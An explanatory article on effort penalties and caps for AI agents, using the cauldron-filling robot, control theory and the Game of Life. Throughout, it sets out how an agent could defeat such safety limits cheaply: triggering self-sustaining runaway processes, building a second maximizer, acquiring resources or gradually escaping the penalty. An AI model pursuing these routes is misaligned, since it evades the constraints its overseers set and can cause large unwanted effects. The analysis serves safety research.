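# Effort penalties on AI agents and the cheap extreme strategies that defeat them

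## What is an effort penalty, and why charge an AI agent for effort?

An effort penalty is an amount that designers subtract from an AI agent's score in proportion to the effort the agent spends. An agent here is a system that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, such as a walking robot or a language model that searches the web and runs programs for a user. Effort can mean energy, time, number of actions or computation. Engineers already use such penalties to save power and money. In AI safety, the hope is that a penalized agent will do its task modestly and then stop. How well this works depends on how closely the agent's effort tracks its effect on the world.

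### Why a goal that can be met still invites excess

Theorists usually describe an agent by how it scores plans. A utility function assigns a number to every possible outcome. Since the agent cannot be sure which outcome a plan will lead to, it calculates the plan's expected utility, which is the average of those numbers weighted by each outcome's probability. A maximizer picks whichever plan has the highest expected utility.

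Take a robot with orders to fill a cauldron. The case comes from Nate Soares, who used it in a 2017 talk at Google as executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that works on pointing advanced AI at the goals its operators intend. The transcript, MIRI's *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome*, takes its scene from Disney's *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to carry water and ends up with a flooded workshop. Mickey's order, as a utility function, is about as simple as one can be:

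U = 1 if the cauldron is full, 0 if it is empty

The robot can keep finding reasons to do more work, even though there is only one cauldron and a second cauldron's worth of water earns nothing. It ranks plans by expected utility, which here is just the probability that the cauldron ends up full, and that probability can always go up a little. The cauldron might leak, or "full" might mean slightly above the brim. Arbital's *Task (AI goal)*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, adds that the robot's camera or memory might be faulty. A reasoner who allows for such possibilities never reaches a probability of exactly 1 (statisticians know this as Cromwell's rule), so for any plan there may be another that takes more work and does slightly better. Even at 99.9%, the robot fetches another bucket. Arbital's version has a deadline of one o'clock, which doesn't change the argument.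 The entry *soft optimizer* on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, describes the extreme case. If every option has a better one that needs one more erg, a tiny unit of energy, the agent ends up using all the energy in the universe.

Mickey omitted the other things he cares about from the robot's function, so they do not hold the robot back. The MIRI talk gives a mock version of the fuller function, with −10 for a flooded workshop, −1,000,000 if someone dies, +0.2 if the result is funny, and many more terms still missing. A flood counts for zero in the robot's function, so the robot would cause one to gain even a hundredth of a percent in certainty.

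Mickey wanted mild optimization, which means pursuing a goal well enough without pushing it to extremes. In an example from *soft optimizer*, a mild agent is told to paint one car pink. It paints the car and stops, without working further to improve the twentieth decimal place of its score.

One familiar candidate for a mild agent is the satisficer, which accepts any plan whose expected score reaches a set threshold. The idea goes back to the economist Herbert Simon in the 1950s. *Guaranteed satisficing and finite regret* (2018) explains part of its appeal, which is that the agent can stop searching once it finds a good enough option. With a threshold of 0.95, the robot may fill the cauldron and stop, but it may also flood the workshop, since that plan clears 0.95 too. Arbital acknowledges that the threshold permits a modest plan without ruling out excess effort. An effort penalty would give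 the satisficer a reason to prefer the smaller plan.

### The penalty, the cap and the units of effort

With an effort penalty, the agent's score for a plan becomes

score = expected utility − λ × effort

where λ, the penalty weight, is the amount of score the agent loses per unit of effort. Suppose effort is the number of trips to the well and λ is 0.001. Ten trips fill the cauldron and leave the robot 99% sure of it. Say that each trip after that, with another look and a top-up, removes nine tenths of the remaining doubt. The eleventh trip raises the probability from 0.99 to 0.999, a gain of 0.009 for a charge of 0.001, so the robot makes it. The twelfth would gain 0.0009 for the same charge. The robot stays home. The endless series of slightly better plans still exists, but from the twelfth trip on each one costs more than it brings.

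If the weight is too high, the best-scoring plan is to do nothing. At λ = 0.1, the ten necessary trips incur a penalty of 1.0 and earn a reward of 0.99.

An effort cap is a fixed upper limit on the effort an agent may use. The agent maximizes expected utility among the plans that stay within the limit. Designers have to know roughly how many trips to the well the job needs, but they don't have to decide how many points each trip is worth. A cap alone does not penalize effort below the limit, so a robot capped at twenty trips makes all twenty.

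Both a penalty and a cap need a unit of effort. In robotics the unit is usually energy, or a stand-in such as the force the motors apply. For language-model agents it is often the number of actions, meaning calls to tools such as a search engine or a code interpreter. In *CARE-PO*, Ye, Yao and colleagues (2026) examined 221 attempts at a benchmark of long research tasks and judged that 68% of all calls could be removed without breaking the chain of evidence. Their training method penalizes calls and also caps them at twenty. Caps alone are common too. According to *Learning When Not to Act* (2026), several earlier methods for training tool-using models limit excess calls with a hard cap per attempt.

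Effort can also be measured in computation. Language models reason by writing out tokens, which are short pieces of text, and *Adaptive Entropy-Sparing for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) gives the common formula for discouraging long-winded reasoning as reward − β × number of tokens. This is the effort penalty with β in place of λ. The paper criticizes this penalty for applying equally to the steps that lead to the answer and to padding. The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek lists an exponential token penalty among its means of controlling reasoning effort in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026). Interest in computation as a scarce resource is much older than these models. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* traces the idea of bounded optimality to the mid-1980s. Under this idea, the best agent is the one whose program makes the best use of the limited machine it runs on.

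Time is the simplest kind of effort to measure, and a designer can penalize each second or set a deadline. Different measures of effort don't always match. A robot that stands still for an hour planning its route uses a lot of time and computation but almost no motor energy.

### The case for charging effort

Large changes to the world usually take a lot of work. Draining a lake takes more pumping than emptying a bath, and the broom had to carry far more water to flood the workshop than to fill the cauldron. Every excess in the standard story takes extra work (more buckets, more checking, more guarding against leaks), so an effort penalty applies to each of them.

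The penalty also spares designers from having to list everything that matters, which nobody knows how to do completely. Without it, Mickey would have to add the flood, the injuries and everything else to that unfinished utility function to keep the robot from flooding the workshop. To penalize effort, he only needs to measure how much the robot exerts, and he can do that without foreseeing the particular way in which it would go too far.

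Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), describes a family of proposals for agents that optimize less strongly, based on the intuition that finding a way to cheat on a task takes more optimization than finding the behaviour the designers wanted. If so, an agent penalized for thinking will tend to settle on the ordinary solution before it finds the perverse one. Yudkowsky argues in *Limited AGI* that an artificial general intelligence (AGI) that handles limited tasks may need only limited material and cognitive power, and that it is safer not to run a dangerous search than to run it and hope for a harmless answer. The case for limiting search is plausible for penalties on thinking but less so for penalties on acting, since a perverse plan that is hard to find may be easy to carry out.

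People usually stop when more work is no longer worth it. Someone leaving the house may check the stove twice, then go. For language models, extra work can even do harm. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) measured a model's accuracy as its reasoning budget rose in steps of 500 tokens, and found that beyond roughly 7,000 tokens, further reasoning changed right answers to wrong ones more often than wrong answers to right ones. With a suitable penalty on tokens, the model would have stopped sooner and answered more accurately.

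### What control costs achieve in engineering

Control engineers have charged machines for effort for decades. Their textbook method, the linear quadratic regulator, picks the controls that keep the running total of this cost as low as possible:

cost = xᵀQx + uᵀRu

Here x is the machine's deviation from where it should be, u is the control it applies, and the matrices Q and R set how much each counts. R corresponds to λ. The lecture notes *LQR* describe solutions of this kind as among the most widely used methods in robotics and control design.

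Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from a reward, adopted the same kind of penalty. In Farama Foundation's *Half Cheetah*, a standard test task, a simulated two-legged runner earns reward for forward speed and loses 0.1 times the sum of its squared joint torques. It can apply a torque between −1 and 1 at each of six joints. The penalty per step is therefore 0.6 at full torque on all six and 0.15 at half torque, so halving the torque cuts the penalty to a quarter. Designers choose the weight, here 0.1, by taste and testing. Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium MuJoCo v5 Environments* advises people who bring their own robot to start at zero and raise the weight as needed.

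In *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?*, Seyde, Gilitschenski and colleagues (2021) worked out how different charges for force affect an ideal controller. Let a be the force, between −1 and 1, and let k be how much a unit of force improves the future reward at that moment. With no charge, the controller maximizes k × a, so it applies full force in one direction or the other, however small k is. Engineers call this bang-bang control. If the charge equals the size of the force, the controller does nothing when k is between −1 and 1 and applies full force otherwise. With a squared charge, the controller maximizes k × a − a², which gives a = k/2 until the force reaches its limit, so it pushes gently when little is at stake and harder as the stakes rise. Advocates of effort penalties want something very close to this from agents in general.

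Experiments with walking robots support the theory. Fu, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Minimizing Energy Consumption Leads to the Emergence of Gaits in Legged Robots*, rewarded a four-legged robot for holding a target speed and penalized it for using mechanical energy. Without any instruction about gait, it learned to walk at low speed, trot at medium speed and bounce at high speed, much as horses and sheep change gait to save energy. Kordos, Franz and colleagues (2026), in *LoComposition*, trained the same kind of robot with and without a penalty on mechanical power. The penalty cut the energy used per unit of weight and distance by 76%, from 1.18 to 0.28, and changed the robot's gait from a bound to a trot. The penalized robot still lifted its feet higher on rough ground (5.7 centimetres) than on flat ground (2.3 centimetres). It did somewhat worse on the hardest simulated terrain, but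 on a real obstacle course with two platforms and a ramp it succeeded in four runs of five, while the robot trained without the penalty succeeded in none.

When Kordos and colleagues kept the penalty on power use but removed the hard limits on torque, joint speed and posture, the program exploited flaws in the simulator. It exceeded the limit it broke most often in 53% of control steps, compared with 0.5% when the limits were in place. The power penalty did not rule out a strategy that its designers had not foreseen.

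An effort penalty can also teach an agent to avoid acting. In some of the tasks that Seyde and colleagues tried, rewards were rare and actions were heavily penalized, and most of the controllers learned to avoid the penalty and never found the reward. Ye and colleagues saw a language model drift toward making no tool calls partway through training with a conventional efficiency reward. They point out that subtracting a penalty for each step does not guarantee that a success scores higher than a failure that took few steps, so they multiply the value of the result by an efficiency factor instead.

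Effort penalties have generally worked well in engineering, but the evidence comes from a special setting. A running robot affects its surroundings through its own legs, and a small torque produces a small movement. A simulated runner can't make a phone call, spend money or switch on another machine, so the penalty only has to favor the gentler of several ways to move the same body.

The main objection to effort penalties as a safety measure is that they penalize the work an agent does but ignore the size of its effects. A plan that takes the agent almost no effort can still change the world far more than the task requires, and it may therefore score best under the penalty. These cheap extreme strategies take two main forms. The agent may start a self-sustaining process, which continues or grows after the agent stops acting. Or it may build a maximizer to do the task. For example, *soft optimizer*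 describes a hypothetical, sufficiently advanced intelligence that does this out of something like laziness, because building the second machine is less work than finishing the task.

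## Why can the extreme plan score best after effort is charged?

### Where the argument comes from

*laziness in ai*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, gives an appealing example of how effort penalties could help. An AI that values smiles on human faces could speak friendly words to everybody, or it could wire up everyone's facial muscles into permanent smiles. The wiring would need far more energy, so an AI penalized for every joule it uses may well choose the friendly words. The penalty works in this example because the horrible plan also takes more effort. The discussion also suggests penalizing the computation used in planning, so that the AI prefers simple plans that people can follow. It presents these penalties as a helpful extra tool, without guarantees.

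Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at MIRI, objected that a horrible plan can be easy. He makes the argument across several Arbital entries on AI systems that carry out limited orders. Arbital defines a task as a goal that an agent can satisfy as fully as possible in a bounded region of space, in a limited time and with limited effort. *Task-directed AGI* adds that a finished task should not keep getting more attractive as the agent puts more work into it. These conditions ensure that the agent can finish the job with limited work, but not that the result is harmless. Yudkowsky treats these as separate worries, using "excess efforts" for a broom that floods the workshop to fill one cauldron and "excess impacts" for a broom that fills the cauldron by one o'clock and then destroys the world.

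An effort penalty is meant to prevent extreme outcomes, but it may not prevent all of them. Arbital's *Mild optimization* explains that an agent could find a solution that counts as "not actually trying that hard" and still turn the galaxies into pink-painted cars. Yudkowsky's remedy is to penalize the agent for the power of any other optimizing process it starts, even if starting it took very little effort. He thought the problem would be hard to exhibit in the learning algorithms of the time or to capture in a toy model, and expected more from mathematical analysis of idealized agents.

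Yudkowsky describes two plans of this kind in his March 2016 Arbital article, *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI*. In one, an agent fills a cauldron using a self-replicating robot, which goes on to flood inhabited areas. In the other, an agent paints cars pink using nanotechnology that keeps copying itself after the last car is painted. Yudkowsky uses the robot example to argue for limiting an agent's impact, but he doesn't estimate how much effort either plan would take.

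Later that year, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016) included a section on mild optimization in a MIRI research agenda, *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They observe that many AI systems are already mild because they lack resources and capabilities, and that designers will be less and less able to rely on this. They neither propose an effort penalty nor set out the case against one, but they say nobody yet knows how to penalize "optimizing too hard", because nobody knows how to measure optimization. As one step, they suggest penalizing displays of high intelligence in a way designed to make the system finish quickly and waste little, instead of merely acting less intelligently.

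Taylor and colleagues come closest to the objection in their remark about satisficers. A satisficer would be safe if it found the easy strategies before the extreme ones, but they doubt that it always would. A clever system told to make at least 1,234,567 paper clips with 99.9% probability might first consider making as many as physically possible. That plan is extreme, yet it takes almost no thought to come up with. They also warn that reducing a system's capabilities to a safe level works only if the system does not respond by acquiring more resources or outsourcing its computation to the physical world.

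Yudkowsky and Soares later retold the story of the lazy intelligence that builds a second machine for general readers in *Can we just make it lazy?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. None of these texts gives numbers for the comparison, but a short calculation shows that the outcome depends heavily on how much effort the extreme plan takes.

### Three prices for the extreme plan

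Suppose an agent has three options. It can do nothing, which scores 0. It can follow a careful plan, which succeeds with probability 0.90 and takes 10 units of effort. Or it can follow an extreme plan, which succeeds with probability 0.999. Success is worth 1 point, so each plan's score is its probability of success minus λ times its effort. The table shows which option the agent chooses at three effort levels for the extreme plan, under a penalty and under a cap.

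| Effort of the extreme plan | Choice under a penalty | Choice under a cap |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Extreme plan for λ below 0.333, nothing above that | Nothing below 3, extreme plan from 3 up |
| 14 | Extreme plan for λ below about 0.025, careful plan from there to 0.09, nothing above that | Nothing below 10, careful plan from 10 to just under 14, extreme plan from 14 up |
| 10.5 | Extreme plan for λ below about 0.095, nothing above that | Nothing below 10, careful plan from 10 to just under 10.5, extreme plan from 10.5 up |

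The extreme plan succeeds more often than the careful plan. If it also takes three units of effort to the careful plan's ten, no effort penalty can put the careful plan ahead. With a penalty of λ = 0.05 per unit, the extreme plan scores 0.849 and the careful plan 0.40. A larger λ widens the gap because the careful plan is penalized for more units.

If the extreme plan takes 14 units of effort, the case resembles that of the smiles. The plan adds 0.099 of success for four extra units of effort, which is worthwhile only until λ passes 0.099 ÷ 4, or about 0.025. The careful plan stays worth doing until λ reaches 0.90 ÷ 10, or 0.09. Between those values, the careful plan scores best, as the penalty's designers hoped. At λ = 0.05, for example, it scores 0.40 and the extreme plan scores 0.299.

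At 10.5, the extreme plan takes more effort than the careful one, so the careful plan scores higher once λ passes 0.198. But at that point both plans score about −1.08, which is far worse than doing nothing. At λ = 0.092, for instance, the careful plan already scores −0.02, while the extreme plan still scores 0.033. As λ rises, the agent therefore goes straight from the extreme plan to doing nothing.

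The dividing line is a price of 11.1. For the penalty to select the careful plan, λ has to be high enough to make the extreme plan's extra success a bad buy and low enough to leave the careful plan above zero. Both can hold only if the careful plan delivers more success per unit of effort:

0.90 ÷ 10 > 0.999 ÷ (effort of the extreme plan)

which means that the extreme plan has to take more than 11.1 units. Being somewhat more laborious than the careful plan isn't enough. It has to be at least 11% more laborious, to make up for succeeding 11% more often.

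Designers can shrink that margin by improving the careful plan. If it succeeded with probability 0.99 for the same ten units of effort, the dividing line would fall to about 10.1 units. With λ between 0.018 and 0.099, the agent would then choose it over an extreme plan that takes 10.5 units. If the extreme plan takes only 3 units, the improvement does not change the agent's choice.

### Which plans a penalty can reach

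The same rule holds for any number of plans. On a chart, each plan is a dot, with effort along the bottom and probability of success up the side. We can rule out any plan if another succeeds at least as often for less work. The remaining dots form the frontier of success against effort, or Pareto front. When the extreme plan requires an effort of 3, the careful plan is not on the frontier.

On a plot of success against effort, plans with equal scores lie on a straight line with slope λ, because each extra unit of effort must add λ to success to break even. The agent chooses the plan on the highest such line. That plan always lies on the frontier's upper concave edge, which is the shape a string would take if stretched tightly over the top of the plotted plans. A plan below this edge loses at every λ. If the extreme plan takes 10.5 units of effort, the straight line from doing nothing to the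 extreme plan has a height of 0.951 at effort 10. The careful plan takes that much effort but has a success of only 0.90, so it falls below the edge. If the extreme plan takes 14 units, the line's height at effort 10 is only 0.714, and the careful plan is well above it.

The earlier example of the water-carrying robot had no dips. The first ten trips produced most of the gain, and each later trip brought a tenth of the gain of the one before, so every sensible stopping point lay on the string. Diminishing returns of this kind make effort penalties work smoothly.

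Machine-learning researchers meet dips in their own work. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue that people who train neural networks should often replace fixed penalties with explicit limits. One of their examples asks for the lowest possible value of cos(x), with x between 0 and π/2, while sin(x) stays at or below some limit, such as 0.5. The answer for that limit is x = π/6, where sin(x) is exactly 0.5. With a penalty, the problem becomes finding the lowest value of

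cos(x) + c × sin(x)

For any c below 1, the minimum is at x = π/2, where sin(x) is 1 and breaks the limit. For any c above 1, the minimum is at x = 0, where sin(x) is 0 and the main goal gets its worst possible score. The two ends tie at c = 1, so no value of c puts the minimum at π/6. Similarly, no value of λ makes the careful plan score best when the extreme plan's effort is 10.5.

*The Operable Pareto Front* (2026), a paper on scheduling computing work with drones, proves the general result for any weighted sum of goals. It also explains why its own problem has dips: some of the choices come in whole units, and the power a drone needs for propulsion does not simply rise or fall. An AI agent's options often come in whole units too, such as whether or not to start a self-replicating robot.

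Experiments also support this. *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (2025) compared ways of training programs with several goals. A method that added the goals into one weighted score missed solutions in the frontier's dips, even after trying eleven different weightings. Pareto Q-learning, which keeps the goals separate while it learns, found most of the solutions.

A steeper penalty helps a little. If designers penalize the square of effort, the careful plan's 10 units count as 100, and an extreme plan's 10.5 units count as about 110. The effort below which the extreme plan scores higher drops from 11.1 units to about 10.54, so at 10.5 units it still scores slightly higher. If the extreme plan takes only 3 units, no penalty that rises with effort can help, because the careful plan always gets the larger penalty.

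### What a cap can and cannot fix

Ramirez and colleagues note that a cap on effort can reach every trade-off on the frontier, including those in the dips that a weighted sum misses. When the extreme plan requires an effort of 10.5, a cap of 10.2 rules it out and leaves the careful plan as the best option, a result that no λ can produce.

The cap has only half a unit of room. To set it, designers must know the careful plan's effort to within 5%, and real jobs vary more than that. If a leaky bucket sometimes raises the careful plan's effort to 11 units, a cap of 10.2 makes the robot fail on those days, while a cap of 11 allows the extreme plan every day. The cap would have much more room if the extreme plan took 14 units. If it took 3, any cap that allowed the careful plan would also allow the extreme one.

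A cap also has to apply to every run separately. A limit on average effort would let the robot work harder on a bad day, but it would also let it use the extreme plan in some runs by choosing between plans at random. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) shows, for a standard class of decision problems, that an agent can reach any point on an edge between two neighboring corners of the frontier by randomizing its choice in a single situation. Suppose average effort may not exceed 10 and the extreme plan requires 10.5. The agent does best by following the extreme plan 95% of the time and doing nothing otherwise, which succeeds in 95.1% of runs, against 90% for the careful plan. If the extreme plan required 14 and the average limit were 12, the agent would use the careful and extreme plans half the time each.

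### When the utility has no upper limit

Success here is worth at most 1 point, and this limit rules out some extreme plans. At λ = 0.05, a plan that takes more than 20 units of effort loses more than it could gain, so the agent prefers to do nothing. In general, an agent will never use more effort than its greatest possible gain divided by λ.

Without an upper limit on the gain, there is no such ceiling. Suppose Mickey gives the robot a point for every full cauldron, and the extreme plan, at 14 units of effort, fills a million of them with probability 0.999. It now scores 999,000 − 14λ, while the careful plan, which fills one cauldron, still scores 0.90 − 10λ. The extreme plan is worth doing until λ passes about 71,000, while the careful plan stops being worth doing at λ = 0.09, as before. The robot would choose the careful plan at some λ only if the extreme plan took more than 11 million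 units of effort.

An open-ended reward causes trouble even if the robot carries all the water itself. If the supply of cauldrons is endless and each further one brings one point and takes ten trips, the robot nets 1 − 10λ points per cauldron. It therefore never stops if λ is below 0.1 and never starts if λ is above 0.1. This is the all-or-nothing behavior of bang-bang control again. Yudkowsky's requirement that a task have a point of full completion rules out this behavior, but not a low-effort extreme plan for a task that can be completed, as the charges of 3 and 10.5 show.

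### Why not raise λ until the agent is safe?

Raising the effort penalty λ far enough will stop an agent from picking the extreme plan, provided the possible gain is limited and the plan takes some effort. But a penalty that high can also stop the agent from doing its task. In the example, λ = 0.34 deters the agent from the extreme plan even when that plan's effort is 3, but it also deters the agent from doing anything else, so the cauldron stays empty.

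A plan is worth doing only while the effort penalty λ is below its success per unit of effort, so the least efficient plans drop out first as λ rises. The careful plan drops out at λ = 0.09, while an extreme plan that takes 3 units of effort stays in until λ = 0.333. Raising λ therefore removes the careful plan first when a low-effort extreme plan is available.

Starting with a very high λ, at which the agent does nothing, and lowering it step by step can still lead straight to the extreme plan. This approach works if the extreme plan takes 14 units of effort, because the agent then carries out the careful plan first, once λ falls below 0.09. If the extreme plan takes 10.5 or 3 units, the agent carries out that plan first, with no milder version of the behavior beforehand to alert anyone.

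Finding the right weight usually takes several attempts. Ramirez and colleagues replicate a case in which researchers wanted to remove half of a neural network's connections, and it took seven rounds of training to find a penalty weight that came within one percentage point of that target. They add that a weight that works for one task may fail on another. A bad guess in their field wastes a training run, but a bad guess for a capable agent acting in the world can lead it to carry out the extreme plan. Designers can lower that risk by testing in simulation or by reading the agent's plans before it acts, though simulation can only reveal low-effort extreme plans that are possible inside it.

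Companies also have a reason to keep λ low. In *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, from If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares consider training an AI on problems that penalize it for doing too much or persisting too long. They guess that AI companies would not do this because it would cut into profits. Companies do already penalize their models for long reasoning and needless tool calls, but those penalties save money. A λ high enough to make an agent abandon difficult jobs would lose its maker customers.

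The best argument for a higher λ is that it discourages long searches for a plan. *Exploring Mild Behaviour in Embedded Agents* (Kinniment, 2022) compares such a search to buying tickets from a machine, each printed with a random number between 0 and 1. The player can buy any number of tickets and cash in the highest. If the best ticket so far is x and each ticket costs c, another ticket brings an average gain of (1 − x)² ÷ 2 before its cost, so the player should stop once x reaches 1 − √(2c). That threshold is 0.9 when c is 0.005 and 0.8 when c is 0.02. If c is above 0.5, the player should not buy any tickets. An agent penalized for thinking should likewise accept the first plan that is good enough. Kinniment suggests that this partly protects the penalty, since an agent that searches less is less likely to find a way around it.

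That protection depends on which plans the agent finds early. If careful plans are common and extreme ones are rare and intricate, a short search will probably end in a careful plan. In the paper-clip example from Taylor and colleagues, however, the extreme plan is "make as many as possible", which is about as simple as a plan can be, and Kinniment expects penalties on computation to favor simple plans. The protection can also fail over time, because an agent with a constant chance at each step of choosing an action that frees it from the penalty will almost certainly do so eventually. With a chance of 0.1% per step, the probability reaches 63% after a thousand steps. An agent that has partly escaped the penalty also searches harder, which makes further escape more likely, so Kinniment warns that a small change in the penalty's strength could change behavior sharply and in ways that are hard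 to foresee. Kinniment finds the general direction promising but does not expect a straightforward version to keep real agents mild.

A value of λ that is right today can also become too low. Take the favorable case, where the careful plan takes 10 units of effort, the extreme plan takes 14, and λ is 0.05. Suppose a better version of the agent needs only a quarter of the effort for every plan. The careful plan now takes 2.5 units and scores 0.775, while the extreme plan takes 3.5 and scores 0.824, so the agent switches to the extreme plan even though neither the job nor the penalty has changed. Raising λ fourfold restores the old balance. But the effort needed for the two plans may not fall at the same rate. If the agent discovers a shortcut that brings the extreme plan from 14 units to below 11.1 while the careful plan still takes 10, no new value of λ will make the agent choose the careful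 plan again.

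## How can a small action have an effect without limit?

The effort an extreme plan takes depends largely on where the energy for its effects comes from. If the agent has to supply that energy, a large effect takes a lot of effort, and an effort penalty can discourage it. But the agent only has to set the process off when its surroundings supply the energy.

### Causes that supply energy and causes that release it

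Suppose the robot's well lies ten metres below the workshop, and each bucket holds ten kilograms of water. Lifting ten buckets takes at least 9,800 joules, and the robot's motors must supply all of it. Filling a second cauldron would take another 9,800.

Suppose an earth dam ten metres above the workshop is full to the brim, holding back 1,000 tonnes of water. The robot scrapes a shallow groove across the top. Water runs through the groove and deepens it, which lets more water through. The robot supplies only the energy for the scraping, but the falling water releases about 98 million joules, ten thousand times the energy of the robot's ten trips, and certainly fills the cauldron.

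Julius Robert Mayer, a German physician and an early formulator of the conservation of energy (encyclopedia entry *Mayer, Julius Robert*), discussed causes of this second kind in his 1876 essay "Über Auslösung" ("On Triggering"). *Kleine Ursachen, große Wirkungen* ("Small Causes, Large Effects", 2015) covers his influence on the sociologist Max Weber's theory of causation.

Conservation of energy means the water can't release more energy than it took to lift it, but it sets no ratio between the energy used to trigger the release and the energy released. The same groove would release a thousand times more energy from a reservoir of a million tonnes, and the robot's effort penalty would be the same.

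### The least effort that reaches a distant state

Control theory makes this exact. Let x be how far some quantity has moved from its ordinary level, such as the extra flow of water over the dam, and let u be the agent's push at each moment. The simplest model of how x changes is

dx/dt = ax + u

The number a describes the surroundings. If a is negative, x shrinks back toward zero when the agent stops pushing, and the system is stable. If a is positive, x grows by itself and the system is unstable.

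Suppose x starts at zero and the agent wants it to reach X at time T. Effort here is the total of u² over time, the same squared penalty that engineers use in control problems. Belabbas and Chen (2025), in *On Infinite-horizon Minimum Energy Control*, call minimizing this effort a staple problem of control theory that is entirely solved when T is finite. Lindmark and Altafini (2016), in *Minimum energy control for complex networks*, give the solution for any number of variables. The solution for one variable takes only a few lines.

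A push at time t has T − t left in which to grow or shrink, so by the end it has changed by a factor of e^(a(T−t)). Adding up all the pushes gives

X = ∫ e^(a(T−t)) u(t) dt, from 0 to T

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a standard result about such integrals, puts a ceiling on X²:

X² ≤ W × effort, where W = ∫ e^(2a(T−t)) dt = (e^(2aT) − 1) ÷ 2a

Here W measures how much the surroundings help. The agent reaches the ceiling exactly if it makes each push proportional to that push's growth factor. The least possible effort is therefore

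X² ÷ W = 2aX² ÷ (e^(2aT) − 1)

When a is zero, W equals T and the least effort is X² ÷ T. The table gives the least effort needed to reach X = 1,000.

| Time allowed (T) | Unstable, a = 1 | Neutral, a = 0 | Stable, a = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 313,035 | 1,000,000 | 2,313,035 |
| 5 | 91 | 200,000 | 2,000,091 |
| 10 | 0.004 | 100,000 | 2,000,000 |

In the stable system, the effort never falls below 2,000,000, however long the agent waits. *Control Principles of Complex Networks* (2015) describes the same leveling off in larger systems, where waiting past a certain point doesn't reduce the energy any further. In the unstable system, waiting until T = 10 instead of T = 5 cuts the effort by a factor of about 22,000. The penalty weight λ would have to rise by the same factor to keep the penalty as large as before. *The optimal trajectory to control complex networks* (2018) gives the general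 rule that, in unstable networks, the minimum energy falls exponentially with the time allowed.

By the same formula, an agent with a fixed 200 units of effort can never move the stable system as far as 10, but it can move the unstable one to 1,484 by T = 5 and to about 220,000 by T = 10.

The best schedule of pushes also differs between the two systems. In the unstable system with T = 10, the agent pushes hardest at the start, with a force of only 0.09, and spends 86% of its effort in the first unit of time. If it stopped pushing then, x would still reach about 865. In the stable system, the agent pushes mostly just before the deadline, with a force that builds to 2,000. Once it stops pushing, x halves every 0.7 units of time. Holding x at 1,000 takes a constant force of 1,000, which adds a million units of effort per unit of time, so an effort penalty in this system limits both the size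 of the effect and how long it lasts.

Squaring the force makes the penalty on gentle pushes especially small, but the stable and unstable systems still differ greatly without squaring. If effort is the total force over time, the stable system needs at least 1,000 units at any T, while the unstable one needs 6.7 at T = 5 and 0.05 at T = 10.

In the earlier comparison, the careful plan took 10 units of effort, and some λ would make the agent choose it only if the extreme plan took more than 11.1. If the extreme plan is to push this unstable system to 1,000, it takes 14 units of effort when the agent allows 5.93 units of time, and 11.1 when it allows 6.05. Waiting 2% longer therefore removes every λ that would have made the agent choose the careful plan.

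Designers could also penalize time. This helps if the agent must keep working while x grows, but the penalty rises slowly compared with the effect. With a = 1, an effect a thousand times larger takes only 6.9 more units of time. A deadline has the further problem that the process continues after the agent stops. If the agent brings x to a harmless 1 by its deadline and then switches off, x passes 22,000 ten units of time later.

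### Starting is cheap and stopping is not

Limiting how hard the agent can push at any moment, instead of its total effort, gives a similar result. Lindmark and Altafini note that an agent under this limit can push a system from rest to every possible state only if no part of the system is stable. In the one-variable case with a force limit of 1, the stable system (a = −1) never gets past 1, while the unstable system (a = 1) reaches 1,000 after 6.9 units of time. Cutting the force limit to 0.001 delays that to 13.8 units.

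Undoing the effect can take far more effort than causing it. In *Controlling complex networks*, Yan, Ren and colleagues (2012) calculated the energy needed to bring a network back to its resting state. If the network tends to move away from that state in every direction, the energy needed falls as more time is allowed, but levels off at a positive amount. For the one-variable system with a = 1, that amount is 2x². Bringing x back from 1,000 therefore takes at least 2,000,000 units of effort, though getting it there may have taken only 0.004. For unlimited time, Belabbas and Chen describe a solution that pushes back with a force of 2ax, so that x shrinks at the same rate it would otherwise have grown.

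An effort penalty can thus make matters worse after a mistake. If the agent notices the runaway process at x = 1, stopping it takes 2 units of effort, and each further unit of time multiplies the effort needed by about 7.4. The penalty therefore favors leaving the process running, unless the agent's utility function gives it a strong reason to stop it. A limit on force can make recovery impossible. With a = 1 and a force of at most 1, the agent cannot bring x back once it has reached 1.

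Real environments have many variables, some stable and some unstable. An agent can produce a large effect with little effort if its actions can influence even one unstable direction. Lindmark and Altafini observe that an infinitesimal push at the start is enough if time is unlimited.

Moving a system to a chosen state is much harder than just disturbing it. Yan and colleagues found that when outside signals drive only one node of a network, moving the whole network to a chosen state can take an enormous amount of energy, because the influence has to reach the other nodes by roundabout paths. This supports the use of effort penalties. A low-effort push mostly sends the surroundings where they already tend to go, so an agent has reason to use it only if that direction serves its goal. A flood, for example, would help an agent fill a cauldron but not paint a portrait.

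### Ten cells that grow forever

The Game of Life, invented by the mathematician John Conway, shows a small start with an unlimited effect in a world simple enough to check completely. Researchers later adapted its rules for SafeLife, a set of tests for side effects of AI agents. The game takes place on an endless grid of square cells, each of them live or dead. Every cell has eight neighbors, and all cells change together in steps known as generations:

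- A live cell with two or three live neighbors stays alive. Any other live cell dies.
- A dead cell with exactly three live neighbors comes alive. Any other dead cell stays dead.

A player sets some cells live at the start and then does nothing more, so the number of cells set is a natural measure of effort. Many small patterns die out or stop growing. A square of four live cells, called a block, never changes, because each of its cells has three live neighbors and no dead cell beside it has more than two.

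The following ten cells behave differently.

```
. . . . . . # .
. . . . # . # #
. . . . # . # .
. . . . # . . .
. . # . . . . .
# . # . . . . .
```

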